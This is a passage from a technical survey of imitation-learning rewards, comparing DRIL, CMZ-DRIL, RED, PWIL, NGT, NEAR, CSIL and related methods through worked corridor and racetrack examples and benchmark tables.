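Practical buffers are much longer. DSAC's holds 500,000 transitions, half of a run of 1 million steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a buffer works, nor does it imply that it fails. It also assumes unlimited demonstrations and a finite number of states and actions, although Chen and colleagues extend it to problems with a linear structure.

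*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty on the squared reward, like the one in LS-IQ, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K episodes of practice, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, compared with 1/√K + 1/√N for earlier methods for comparably general problems. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 100 demonstrations and 100 episodes instead of 10,000 of each. However, the new method's error is measured on the objective with both penalties included, so the two rates describe slightly different errors.

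Zhou and colleagues point out that penalizing squared reward doesn't necessarily make the reward smooth. In a state that only the agent visits, the best reward under their penalty is the same negative constant for every action, unless the permitted rewards exclude it. Their faster convergence therefore doesn't come from a reward that guides the agent back to the demonstrations.

In theory, raising the discount factor γ can also greatly increase the practice an agent needs. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists an upper bound for agents that imitate from states alone, in which the practice required grows as (1 − γ)^−4.5. Going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that bound by more than 30,000. Agents may need less practice than this, but the bound is still a reason for caution about raising γ, the simplest fix for a long corridor.

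The algorithms of Chen and of Zhou and their colleagues add a bonus for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely tried, so it explores even where the learned reward is flat. DAC has no such bonus and relies on random variation in its actions. The proofs for both algorithms with the bonus assume that the agent and the expert start from the same states. Neither guarantee applies to a car that starts sideways on the grass, because the recordings provide an estimate of the return of an expert who started on the track.

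## Disagreement-Regularised Imitation Learning and other measures of unfamiliarity

A discriminator's reward changes whenever the agent's behaviour does. Other methods use only the demonstrations to measure how familiar a state is, so their reward can stay fixed throughout training. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) measures familiarity by the disagreement among several policies cloned from the demonstrations. DRIL penalises the agent where these policies disagree, on the assumption that they disagree mostly in states missing from the demonstrations.

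### How DRIL scores a state

DRIL builds its reward before the agent starts to practise:

1. It draws five datasets from the recorded state-action pairs, picking at random with replacement, so each dataset repeats some pairs and omits others.
2. It trains one cloned policy on each dataset.
3. For a state s and an action a, it computes the variance of the five probabilities that the policies give to a.

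On the track, the five policies might assign steering left probabilities of 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, which have a variance of 0.0002. On the grass, where they have no examples to learn from, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.092. The agent earns +1 if the variance is at or below a threshold and −1 if it is above. Brantley and colleagues set the threshold at the 98th percentile of the variance on the demonstrations, so 98% of the recorded pairs earn +1.

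The agent alternates between steps of reinforcement learning on this reward and steps of behavioural cloning. It needs the cloning steps because low disagreement does not make an action good. If all five policies give steering right a probability of about 0.01, the variance for steering right is close to zero too, and a right turn earns the same +1 as a left turn. Brantley and colleagues also describe a slightly careless expert who steps backwards 10% of the time at one point in a chain of states. Both moves are then familiar, so a policy that always steps back, and never reaches the goal, incurs almost no penalty for disagreement, but the cloning loss does penalise it.

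Brantley and colleagues also proved that DRIL's loss grows in proportion to κT, where T is the length of the task and κ depends on the problem. κ is small if the expert often visits the states that other policies can reach, or if the clones disagree strongly everywhere else. In a three-state problem where behavioural cloning's loss grows as T², κ is at most 12. The bound is 12 because, in a state missing from the demonstrations, the clones' action probabilities are uniformly random between 0 and 1 and so have a variance of 1/12.

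The proof uses the raw variance instead of the thresholded reward and assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy. It also assumes that the expert would encounter little disagreement among the clones, which holds only if the agent starts where the expert did. If the agent started sideways on the grass, even the expert would have to cross states in which the clones disagree.

### The threshold makes a plateau

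In the corridor from the earlier examples, suppose that the clones' variance exceeds the threshold everywhere outside the demonstrated region. Every action there earns −1, however near the agent is to the data. At γ = 0.99, a state d steps away is worth

−100 + 200 × 0.99^d

and moving one step closer adds 2 × 0.99^(d−1). That is twice the gain under SQIL's constants, or about 0.013 at 500 steps, and it fades just as quickly. If the end of an episode is worth zero, an agent 70 or more steps away also does better to quit than to walk back.

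Unlike SQIL, DRIL does not replay the expert's transitions. This is a disadvantage for its agent, which learns only from fresh experience and has to reach familiar states itself before it receives any +1 reward.

The obvious remedy is to use the variance directly, without a threshold. Brantley and colleagues tried this on three Atari games, with three demonstrations per game.

| Version | Space Invaders | Breakout | BeamRider |
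|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |
| DRIL with the raw variance as a penalty | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |
| DRIL without the cloning steps | 102 | 78 | 538 |
| Behavioural cloning | 257 | 3 | 690 |

The raw penalty did worse than the thresholded reward in all three games. But unlike that reward, it is both continuous and never positive. Brantley and colleagues suspect that its sign caused the worse results, since it may have taught the agent to end episodes early. Training on the reward alone did worse than cloning alone in two of the games.

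### A continuous reward with a mean of zero

Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*, kept the reward continuous and corrected its sign. In their tests, a reward that was always negative made an agent balancing a pole on a cart leave the permitted area quickly to escape further penalties. CMZ-DRIL therefore subtracts a running average:

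r = −10 (u − ū)

Here u is the standard deviation of the clones' predictions at the current step. At each step, the average ū becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the latest u.

The subtraction turns the reward into a measure of recent progress. ū − u is the sum of past falls in disagreement, with each fall multiplied by 0.99 for every step since it happened. If disagreement drops by 0.001 with each step down the corridor, the reward settles at +1 per step. It settles at −1 for an agent that walks away at the same speed, and at 0 for one that stands still. These rewards do not depend on distance, so an agent 500 steps away has as much guidance as one 50 steps away. Walking back also earns more than quitting once the average has caught up.

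The subtraction makes a state's value harder to estimate, because the same state earns a positive reward when the agent is approaching the track and a negative one when it is leaving. Once the agent has settled on the track, its reward fades to zero. At γ = 0.99, a lasting fall in disagreement is worth about half as much as it would be without the subtraction.

The guidance also depends on disagreement rising steadily with distance from the demonstrations, which the cloning objective doesn't ensure. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so once five clones with discrete actions disagree completely, moving farther away can't increase their disagreement. CMZ-DRIL's reward is also flat in those states.

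With a single recorded episode of about 1,000 steps, CMZ-DRIL scored 1,690 on HalfCheetah, compared with 708 for behavioural cloning and 277 for DRIL's reward. On Hopper the scores were 1,140, 704 and 244. The CMZ-DRIL reward closed about half the gap between training with no reward and training with the true one. Ford and colleagues took DRIL's threshold from the original paper instead of tuning it for their tasks, so DRIL's low scores are weak evidence against thresholds in general. They also started the robots in the usual way, so they did not test whether a continuous reward helps far from the demonstrations.

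### Gaussian and Beta policies on the racetrack

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) looks more closely at what the thresholded reward does during training. It uses a car-racing game with image input and two continuous controls, one for steering and one for throttle and brake, each between −1 and 1.

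A *Gaussian* policy draws each command from an unbounded bell curve, so the game has to clip commands such as 1.7 to 1. A *Beta* policy draws from a distribution that covers only the range from −1 to 1. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained both kinds of learner on either 1 or 20 laps recorded from a Gaussian or a Beta expert. In the lap they analysed, about 73% of the Gaussian expert's commands needed clipping. The five clones that supplied the reward were always Gaussian.

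Each learner started as a cloned policy, then practised for about 3 million steps. Petrazzini and Antonelo tested the clone, the version with the best game score during training, and the final version, each on 100 new tracks. The table gives the average scores when the policies sampled their actions. The two experts averaged 897 and 913.

| Demonstrations | Learner | Cloned policy | Best DRIL version | Final DRIL version |
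|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lap, Gaussian expert | Gaussian | 30 | 322 | 39 |
| 1 lap, Gaussian expert | Beta | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20 laps, Gaussian expert | Gaussian | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| 20 laps, Gaussian expert | Beta | 758 | 572 | 241 |
| 1 lap, Beta expert | Gaussian | 75 | 341 | 184 |
| 1 lap, Beta expert | Beta | 161 | 200 | 99 |
| 20 laps, Beta expert | Gaussian | 137 | 720 | 240 |
| 20 laps, Beta expert | Beta | 794 | 738 | 267 |

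With one demonstration lap, the best DRIL version beat the best clone by 61% with one expert and 112% with the other. With 20 laps, it was 6% ahead in one case and 7% behind in the other. More laps leave fewer unseen states, so the reward has less to correct.

In all eight rows, the final version scored below the best one, and in five it scored below the clone it started from. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline. Picking the best version required the true game score, and needing that score is the usual obstacle to stopping early. Each row comes from a single training run, so another run could change the exact ranking.

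Petrazzini and Antonelo traced the Beta learners' decline to the reward. During the first 1,000 steps of practice, the clones' variance often stayed below the threshold even when the car drove badly or left the track, so the reward was close to +1 at almost every step. Such a reward hardly distinguishes one action from another, while the updates keep moving the policy away from the clone. A constant +1 would even favour slow driving, because completing the lap ends the episode.

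The formula for continuous actions probably contributes to this. With a single control, the score that DRIL compares with the threshold is

a² × (variance of the clones' predicted commands)

Suppose the variance is 0.2, which is large, and the threshold is 0.05. Full steering (a = 1) scores 0.2 and earns a reward of −1, while gentle steering (a = 0.4) scores 0.032 and earns +1. A car that doesn't steer at all scores 0 in every state. An agent can therefore appear to be in a familiar state just by using its controls lightly. The Gaussian learner's larger commands may be one reason its scores crossed the threshold more often.

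### Predicting a random network

*Random Expert Distillation* needs no cloned policies. The method, known as RED, creates a neural network with random weights that never change, and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on the expert's state-action pairs. The second network learns to do this only on inputs like those it has seen, so a large error marks a pair as unfamiliar. With L as the squared error, the reward is

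exp(−σL)

where the designer chooses σ so that most of the expert's pairs earn nearly 1.

This reward is continuous but still nearly flat far from the data. If σL grows by 0.1 with each step down the corridor, the reward is 0.37 at 10 steps and 0.00005 at 100. At 100 steps, moving one step closer to the data adds about 0.000005. Assuming steady growth is optimistic, because nothing in training makes the error increase with distance. The error can be zero at an unfamiliar point by chance, and RED makes this less likely by training the network to predict several random outputs.

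RED's experiments show that such a reward is useful but has a limit. In a driving task with one human demonstration, RED covered an average of 4,825 units of distance out of a possible 7,485, compared with 1,033 for the cloned policy and 795 for GAIL. The reward was near zero in collisions and near-collisions, so it signalled danger to the agent. RED also had a penalty, which GAIL lacked, for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state. On HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, RED worked well only when it started from a cloned policy. GAIL could start from a random policy, perhaps because its changing reward helps it explore.

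*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* later reported that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that RED may also perform poorly when the starting policy is far from the expert's. Its method adds an estimate of the agent's own distribution to encourage exploration early in training.

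A reward that only recognises familiar behaviour can be enough when the agent does not have to explore. *From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) applies RED's idea to a fixed collection of unlabelled recordings. Its method, ReLOAD, trains the predictor on one expert recording, labels every transition in the collection with the negative of the predictor's error, and trains a standard offline learner on the result. Over nine locomotion datasets, ReLOAD's normalised scores add up to 733, compared with 692 for the same learner with the true rewards and 367 for SQIL. The recordings may already contain a chain of transitions from a distant state to the expert's states, and value can spread along that chain without the agent having to practise.

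Chaudhary and Behera support the reward with a theorem that the average error over a broad dataset exceeds the average on expert data if the error is larger on some non-expert transitions. The conclusion does not follow. If the expert's error is 0.1, and half of the other transitions have an error of 0.15 and half an error of 0, the others average only 0.075. An agent in the corridor needs the error to rise with distance from the demonstrations, and even a corrected theorem about averages would not show that it does.

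### Paying for nearness

A distance to the demonstrations is defined in every state and grows as the agent moves away from them, at least in the coordinates used to measure it. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) bases its reward on the *Wasserstein distance* from optimal transport theory. This distance treats the agent's state-action pairs as piles of earth and the expert's as holes, and measures the least total work needed to move the earth into the holes.

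The best matching of the agent's steps to the expert's depends on the whole episode, so the agent could not receive a reward until the end. PWIL instead matches each step, as it happens, to the nearest expert step that is not yet fully matched. Suppose the expert's recorded positions are 0 and 10, and the agent visits 6 and then 10. PWIL matches 6 with 10, a distance of 4, and then must match 10 with 0, a distance of 10. The total is 14, while the best matching has a total of only 6. In their experiments, Dadashi and colleagues found that PWIL's total was close to the best one.

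Each recorded pair has room for a limited number of the agent's steps, which makes the agent visit everything the expert visited. When Dadashi and colleagues removed this limit, performance dropped significantly on three of the robots. But the limit also makes the reward depend on the agent's history, a drawback that the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the trade-off for avoiding adversarial training. This dependence puts an agent that starts far from the demonstrations at a disadvantage. In a 1,000-step episode with 50 recorded pairs, each pair has room for 20 steps, so a 100-step walk back fills five of them before the agent arrives.

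PWIL then converts cost into reward. If x is the typical difference from the matched expert pair, measured in standard deviations of the expert's data, the reward is

5 exp(−5x)

PWIL's reward is 5 for a perfect match, 0.41 at half a standard deviation, 0.034 at one and 0.0002 at two. So although the distance PWIL computes keeps growing, the reward barely changes with it outside the neighbourhood of the data.

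Within that neighbourhood, PWIL works very well. It was the first method to make a simulated humanoid run consistently from a single demonstration, with scores above 7,000, while the threshold for success in earlier work was 5,000. It also outperformed DAC on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah.

GMMIL, another distance-based method, rewards a state-action pair for its average similarity to the expert's pairs, and can subtract its average similarity to the agent's own pairs. Arulkumaran and Lillrank included GMMIL in their equal-effort comparison, along with RED and a version of DRIL that used its reward without the cloning steps.

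| Task | Behavioural cloning | DRIL's reward | RED | GMMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 629 | 414 | 403 | 591 |
| HalfCheetah | 509 | −1,416 | −1,374 | 226 |
| Hopper | 1,006 | 762 | 641 | 1,193 |
| Walker2D | 220 | 591 | 548 | 645 |

GMMIL was the best of the newer methods overall, though it used over 10 GB of memory, ten times as much as the others. DRIL's reward and RED beat cloning only on Walker2D. They failed completely on HalfCheetah, where an episode can't end early, so part of their success elsewhere may come from the bonus for staying upright.

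### A wall between near points

Distance helps only if the agent can travel between nearby states in few steps. Suppose the expert's recorded state is at (0, 0) and the agent is at (0, 2), with a wall between them whose only gap is 10 steps to the side. The distance is 2, but the agent needs 22 steps to get back: 10 along the wall, 2 through the gap and 10 back on the other side.

With a reward equal to minus the straight-line distance, the agent earns −2 per step by staying at the wall. Each of the first ten steps towards the gap lowers the reward, which reaches −10.2 at the corner. At γ = 0.9, staying forever returns −20 and the journey through the gap returns −47, so the best policy is to stay. At γ = 0.99, staying returns −200 and the journey returns more than −127, so the journey is better, but the agent still has to discover it despite the falling reward.

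Counting the steps of the actual route would solve the problem. The distance would start at 22 and fall by 1 with every correct step. But an agent cannot compute this distance without knowing how its actions change the state.

The choice of coordinates matters even without walls. When Dadashi and colleagues stopped rescaling each measurement by its standard deviation, PWIL's scores dropped significantly on every robot except Hopper. For a door-opening task with a robot hand, they learned the distance from 25 human demonstrations by training a network to align video frames that show the same stage of the task. With this distance, the hand consistently opened the door even though the door's position changed in each episode.

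Offline results in mazes support the same conclusion. Chaudhary and Behera report a total score of 396 over six maze datasets for OTR, a transport reward that compares states directly. AILOT, which compares states in a learned space that reflects the agent's intentions, scored 428, and ReLOAD scored 425. Both scored about five points per dataset higher than OTR, which is within the variation between training runs.

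### Rewards meant to reach farther

In *Noise-Guided Transport*, Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026) combine RED's random network with optimal transport. They argue that RED falls short because it learns only from the expert. Their method, NGT, trains the prediction error h to be low on the expert's pairs and high on the agent's, while keeping its slope at or below about 1. The largest possible gap between h's averages on the two sets of pairs then equals the Wasserstein distance between them.

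The limit on slope changes the ideal reward model in the corridor. If an agent has explored only the part from 300 to 500 steps away, a perfect discriminator can be flat across all of it. NGT's ideal error can't be flat there, because the gap is largest when h rises by one unit for each unit of distance from the demonstrated region, including across the stretch that nobody has visited.

NGT then uses exp(−h) as the reward, which loses much of this advantage. The table shows how much reward an agent gains by moving 0.1 closer if every method measures the same distance x. The last column has the form used in Ciosek's experiments.

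| Distance x | Threshold at 0.3 | PWIL: 5 exp(−5x) | NGT: exp(−x) | Ciosek: 1 − x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.064 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00015 | 0.014 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0007 | 0.99 |

Only the last reward gives a strong direction at every distance, but it is negative beyond x = 1, which brings back the incentive to quit. The exponential rewards avoid this, but they squeeze large distances into a small range of values.

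Blondé and colleagues report that NGT matched the expert's performance on all their main tasks, including controlling a simulated humanoid, where it needed as few as 20 recorded transitions. Versions of DAC that also estimate a Wasserstein distance did worse, so the transport objective alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers did not test starting states outside the demonstrated region.

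Of the other methods in that comparison, only DiffAIL made progress on the humanoid. It uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from data, and treats larger errors as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) describes a related method, DRAIL, which runs the model once with an "expert" label and once with an "agent" label. The difference between the two errors determines D, and the reward is again −log(1 − D). If the error is 3 units larger with the expert label than with the agent label, the reward is 0.049, and at 10 units it is 0.00005. A diffusion model may be a more reliable discriminator near the data, but this reward flattens out like the others.

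Diwan and colleagues designed their method, NEAR, to keep the reward informative wherever the agent is likely to go. Before the agent practises, they add random noise of several sizes to the expert's motions and train an *energy function* for each size to score how well a motion fits the noisy data. More noise spreads the data over a wider area, so the reward has a slope farther from the expert's motions. They acknowledge that covering the whole space would take infinite noise, so they choose a level large enough to cover the worst policy they expect.

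For a single recorded state in the corridor, noise with a standard deviation of 10 steps leaves practically no examples beyond 50 steps. For an agent 500 steps away to be within three standard deviations, the standard deviation must be about 167 steps. The density of noisy examples at 500 steps is then about 1% of its peak, which is enough to learn from. But at 50 steps it is still 96% of the peak, so the reward barely differs between the recorded state and a state 50 steps away. NEAR deals with this by switching to smaller noise as the agent improves. However, the noise spreads along the coordinates of the state, so, like straight-line distance, it takes no account of walls.

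## Coherent Soft Imitation Learning: a reward read from the cloned policy

DRIL clones the expert five times and measures where the copies disagree. CSIL, the method Watson, Huang and Heess introduce in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), needs only one clone and computes the reward from that clone's action probabilities. It rewards the agent for actions that are more likely under the clone than under random choice. In an unseen state, it is meant to give every action zero reward.

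### Running soft Q-learning backwards

Soft Q-learning turns rewards into Q-values, and Q-values into a policy. CSIL reverses these steps. It starts from a *prior* p(a | s), a policy that gives every action the same probability. The agent pays α log(π(a | s) / p(a | s)) at each step for departing from the prior, so on average random behaviour costs nothing and predictable behaviour costs something. This differs from the usual entropy bonus only by a constant, and the best policy is

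π(a | s) = p(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

Taking logarithms and substituting r + γV(s′) for Q gives

α log(π(a | s) / p(a | s)) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side contains the expert's unknown reward r, but the left-hand side contains only a policy and the prior. CSIL substitutes the cloned policy for π and uses the left-hand side as the agent's reward.

Suppose the car can steer left or right, so the prior gives each action a probability of 0.5. On a familiar left-hand bend, the clone steers left with probability 0.95. At α = 1 the rewards are:

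- steering left on the bend: log(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.64
- steering right on the bend: log(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.30
- either action in an unseen state, where the clone should have no preference: log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

With continuous steering between −1 and 1, the same formula compares probability densities. The prior's density is 0.5 everywhere in that range. If the clone's commands follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, its most likely command gets a reward of 2.8, and a command 0.2 away from it gets −5.2.

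### Potential-based reward shaping

The term γV(s′) − V(s) has the same form as AIRL's shaping term, with V as the *potential* Φ. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such *potential-based reward shaping* never changes the best policy. Along any path, the agent gains each state's discounted potential on arrival and loses the same amount on departure, so only −Φ(start) remains, which the agent can't influence. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the same cancellation to show that shaping preserves the difference in return between any two policies.

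A shaped reward with the right potential could do a great deal for a lost agent. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, a state d steps from the demonstrated region is worth 100 × 0.99^d, ignoring the cost of predictability. With this value as the potential, a step towards the region earns exactly 0 and a step away earns

0.99 × 100 × 0.99^(d+1) − 100 × 0.99^d = −1.99 × 0.99^d

which is −1.8 at 10 steps and −0.013 at 500. The agent could tell the right direction from the reward alone, without waiting for value to spread.

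Using the identity above to compute this reward in the corridor requires knowing what the expert would do there, which the recordings don't show. The clone approximates the expert reasonably well in the demonstrated region, but it has no examples from the corridor, and CSIL assigns a reward of 0 to both directions there. The shaping theorem therefore justifies CSIL's reward where the clone is accurate, but doesn't determine which direction to reward elsewhere.

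### Why the clone is optimal, and why that is not enough

Let an agent follow some policy q under CSIL's reward. In each state, its average reward minus its average cost for departing from the prior is

Σ q α log(π / p) − Σ q α log(q / p) = −α Σ q log(q / π)

The last sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between q and the clone, which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The clone's net return is therefore zero, and no policy can have a higher one. Watson and colleagues call a reward *coherent* when the clone is optimal for it in this way.

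The same calculation applies on the grass, where the clone acts at random, so acting at random is optimal there. Driving like the clone on the bend earns an average reward of 0.49 per step, but the penalty for being predictable is also 0.49 per step. The two cancel, so the track is worth no more than the grass, and the agent has no incentive to return to it.

CSIL avoids this by training the agent at a temperature, β, lower than the α in the reward. The penalty for acting predictably is then smaller than the reward for it. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, if every action kept the car in states like this bend, the track would have a value of 30 at β = 0.5 and 57 at β = 0.1. The grass would still have no value in itself.

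In their neural network experiments, Watson and colleagues found that measuring the penalty against the uniform prior made the policies diverge, so they measure it against the clone instead. Driving like the clone then incurs no penalty, so the track has a value of at least 49 in this example even if the two temperatures are equal.

### Zero on purpose

Watson and colleagues chose a reward of zero in states far from the demonstrations, because the demonstrations contain no evidence for preferring one action to another in those states. They argue that this encourages the agent to return to familiar states, where expert-like actions earn more than zero. An ideal discriminator instead gives its lowest reward in unseen states that the agent visits, and DRIL gives −1 wherever its clones disagree too much.

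This gives the agent a reason to be on the track, but every action on the grass earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which way to go from there. As in SQIL, the agent still depends on value spreading back from the demonstrations. With a reward of 0.49 per step in the demonstrated region and γ = 0.99, moving one step closer to that region is worth 0.18 from 100 steps away and 0.003 from 500, about half as much as with SQIL's constants.

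The low temperature helps once the values have spread. With β = 0.01, which Watson and colleagues used for simulated walking, consistently choosing one of two actions carries a penalty of only 0.007 per step. An agent up to about 430 steps from the region then does better by walking straight there than by wandering. But the agent must first have found the route.

Placing zero between the rewards for good and bad driving also has a drawback. On the bend, an agent that steers left less than 78% of the time has a negative average reward, so it would do better on the grass. A beginner could therefore learn to leave the demonstrated region. CSIL's agent starts above the 78% threshold because it starts as the clone, which steers left 95% of the time.

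### A network that forgets its preferences far from the data

The clone must return to the prior outside the demonstrated region. If an ordinary network happened to assign a probability of 0.99 to steering left on the grass, steering left there would earn log(0.99 / 0.5) = 0.68 per step. That is more than the correct action earns on the bend, so the car could gain reward by circling on the grass.

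Watson and colleagues found that ordinary policy networks often produce extreme commands outside their training data. They replaced the last part of the network with a design called HetStat, short for heteroscedastic stationary. The spread of its predicted commands can vary from state to state (heteroscedastic), but before training its predictions have the same distribution in every state (stationary).

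The last layer of HetStat computes each command as a weighted sum of features, and each weight has a mean and a spread. The features are periodic functions, such as sines, of random combinations of the previous layer's outputs. With enough of them, the features of two distant inputs hardly overlap, so fitting the demonstrations changes the predictions for inputs similar to the demonstrated ones, while predictions for distant inputs keep roughly the broad distribution they had before training.

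The property is exact only with infinitely many features, and the walking tasks used 256. Distance is also measured between the outputs of the previous layers, so an unseen state can still get a large reward if the network maps it close to a recorded one. Watson and colleagues tried to run CSIL with an ordinary network for comparison, but the rewards varied so much in size that training failed numerically.

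CSIL also corrects its reward during practice. It raises the reward r on demonstrations, and on the agent's own transitions it lowers

r − 1 + exp(−r)

This expression is smallest at r = 0. It equals 0.37 at r = 1 and 0.72 at r = −1, so the correction pulls accidental rewards towards zero from both sides. It would also flatten an accidental slope in the reward that led back to the track. The correction mattered most with few demonstrations, when the clone was least reliable. Because of this correction, CSIL's reward changes during training, though it starts from a fitted clone instead of random weights.

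### The 2023 tests

The test closest to a shifted start used two small grid worlds. The "dense" grid has four goals, and episodes can start anywhere. The "sparse" grid has one start, one goal and one forbidden state. Watson and colleagues trained every method without wind, then added "wind", a random disturbance that pushes the agent off course. The table includes a simple reward, similar to the one in SQIL, that separates recorded state-action pairs from all others.

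| Method | Dense, still | Dense, windy | Sparse, still | Sparse, windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.266 | 0.123 | 1.237 | 0.052 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.200 | 0.086 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| Reward for recorded pairs | 0.249 | 0.103 | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| GAIL | 0.253 | 0.105 | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.244 | 0.104 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| CSIL | 0.257 | 0.107 | 1.237 | 0.044 |

In the sparse grid, cloning matched the expert perfectly without wind but lost almost all of its score when wind was added. CSIL and the simple reward for recorded state-action pairs both kept most of the expert's score. CSIL's graded probabilities therefore added nothing measurable in the test where returning to the demonstrated states mattered most. All the reward-based methods also used an exact model of how actions change the state, so they could calculate the value of every square, and no agent had to find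 its way back by trial and error.

On simulated walking and running, CSIL came close to the best of five other methods, including DAC, SQIL and PWIL, across different amounts of data. Its advantage was clearer on a simulated robot hand with many joints, where the adversarial methods were unstable and CSIL matched or beat the cloned policy. On the hand, CSIL also often learned faster than a soft actor-critic agent that was given both the demonstrations and the task's true reward. On the simulated humanoid, CSIL performed poorly even with 200 demonstrations because the cloned policy was poor.

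The plateau was clearer when agents learned from a fixed dataset. With few demonstrations, none of the methods solved the walking tasks. Watson and colleagues attribute this to too little overlap between the dataset and the demonstrations, which left the agent with a sparse reward. With more demonstrations, CSIL achieved reasonable results, partly because it started from a better clone.

### When a positive reward delays success

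CSIL's reward is usually positive for expert-like actions, so the agent may delay finishing a task to keep collecting reward. This is the termination bias that DAC was designed to remove. Watson and colleagues encountered it on tasks such as picking up a can, where success ends the episode.

To fix this, "Coherent Soft Imitation Learning" subtracts an upper bound from the reward so that it is never positive. In the steering example, subtracting 0.64 changes the rewards on the bend to 0 for left and −2.94 for right. In an unseen state, the deliberate zero becomes a penalty of −0.64 for every action. The order of the three rewards stays the same.

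This is safe if only success can end an episode early, as in these tasks. If a crash also ended the episode without a further penalty, the agent would again have an incentive to end it early. Part of the benefit comes from the reward's sign alone. A constant reward of −1 was enough for the agent to learn to lift a block, but not to fit a square nut onto a peg, a harder task on which CSIL's own reward worked.

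### How practice destroys a cloned skill

An agent that starts as a good clone often loses the skill early in reinforcement learning and takes a long time to recover it, even though it should have a large advantage over one that starts from nothing. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) explain in *XQCfD* that the clone is not optimal for a Q-function with random initial weights. The learner moves the policy towards the actions to which that Q-function assigns the highest values, before the Q-function has become accurate.

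A reward model that also starts at random makes matters worse. Xu and colleagues split the performance gap between an adversarial learner and the expert into several parts, including one due to the initial policy and one due to the initial reward. Cloning reduces the policy's part but doesn't change the reward's part, which is divided by the number of training rounds and so is largest early in training.

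Their remedy, CoPT-AIL, initialises the reward to log π(a | s), where π is the cloned policy, and then runs ordinary adversarial training. For a finite set of actions, this initial reward differs from CSIL's only by a scale factor and an additive constant. On eight simulated control tasks, initialising only the policy from the clone did little to speed up learning compared with no cloning, and was unstable on some tasks. Initialising both the policy and the reward made learning faster and steadier.

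Xu and colleagues also prove that this reduces the reward's part of the shortfall, but their bound contains a factor C, the largest value over all states of how often the clone visits a state divided by how often the expert does. If the clone reaches a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. They argue that the clone's probabilities are accurate near the expert's states, which is consistent with this limit.

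Agents can also keep the skill without a learned reward. Palenicek and colleagues' method, XQCfD, rewards only success. It trains the Q-function on the demonstrations before practice, penalises departures from the clone, and uses HetStat. On 11 simulated manipulation tasks, the agents lost little skill when practice began. Without the penalty, they lost the skill completely on six of the tasks and never recovered it. HetStat gave a clear benefit over an ordinary network, also on six tasks, though mostly different ones.

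HetStat matters because the penalty also applies in unseen states. An ordinary clone has arbitrary preferences there, and the penalty would hold the agent to them. A HetStat clone returns to the uniform prior in those states, so the penalty encourages the agent to try varied actions, which is more useful when it is far from the demonstrations.

Continuing to clone during practice is not always a safe alternative. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) finds that when policies learned online after discarding their original data, further cloning made their actions much less varied, so the Q-function learned from a narrow set of repetitive transitions.

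### Fine-tuning pi-0.5

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied CSIL to a much larger policy in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They started from pi-0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot-control model with billions of parameters. Their version, CSIL++, adds larger image encoders and techniques that stabilise the Q-function. These changes helped most when the agent had to learn a precise task from images.

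Training pi-0.5 by reinforcement learning would take too much compute, so Scherer and colleagues adapt it to the tasks with demonstrations and then freeze it. They also clone a much smaller HetStat policy from the same demonstrations and derive the reward from it. Pi-0.5 plans ten actions at a time, while the smaller policy reacts at every step, and the robot executes the average of their commands.

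A *residual* policy, the more common arrangement, learns a correction to add to the large model's command, but it produced a weaker reward in CSIL++. A clone of the corrections mostly learns the large model's approximation errors, so its probabilities distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour less clearly. With averaging, the small policy learns the expert's whole action.

The tests covered six simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task, five random seeds and about 500,000 steps of practice. The table gives median success rates.

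| Task | pi-0.5 | CSIL++ | ResFiT | Policy Decorator | PLD | XQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 82% | 82% |
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 100% | 68% | 56% | 5% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 80% | 94% | 76% | 0% | 10% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 96% | 12% |

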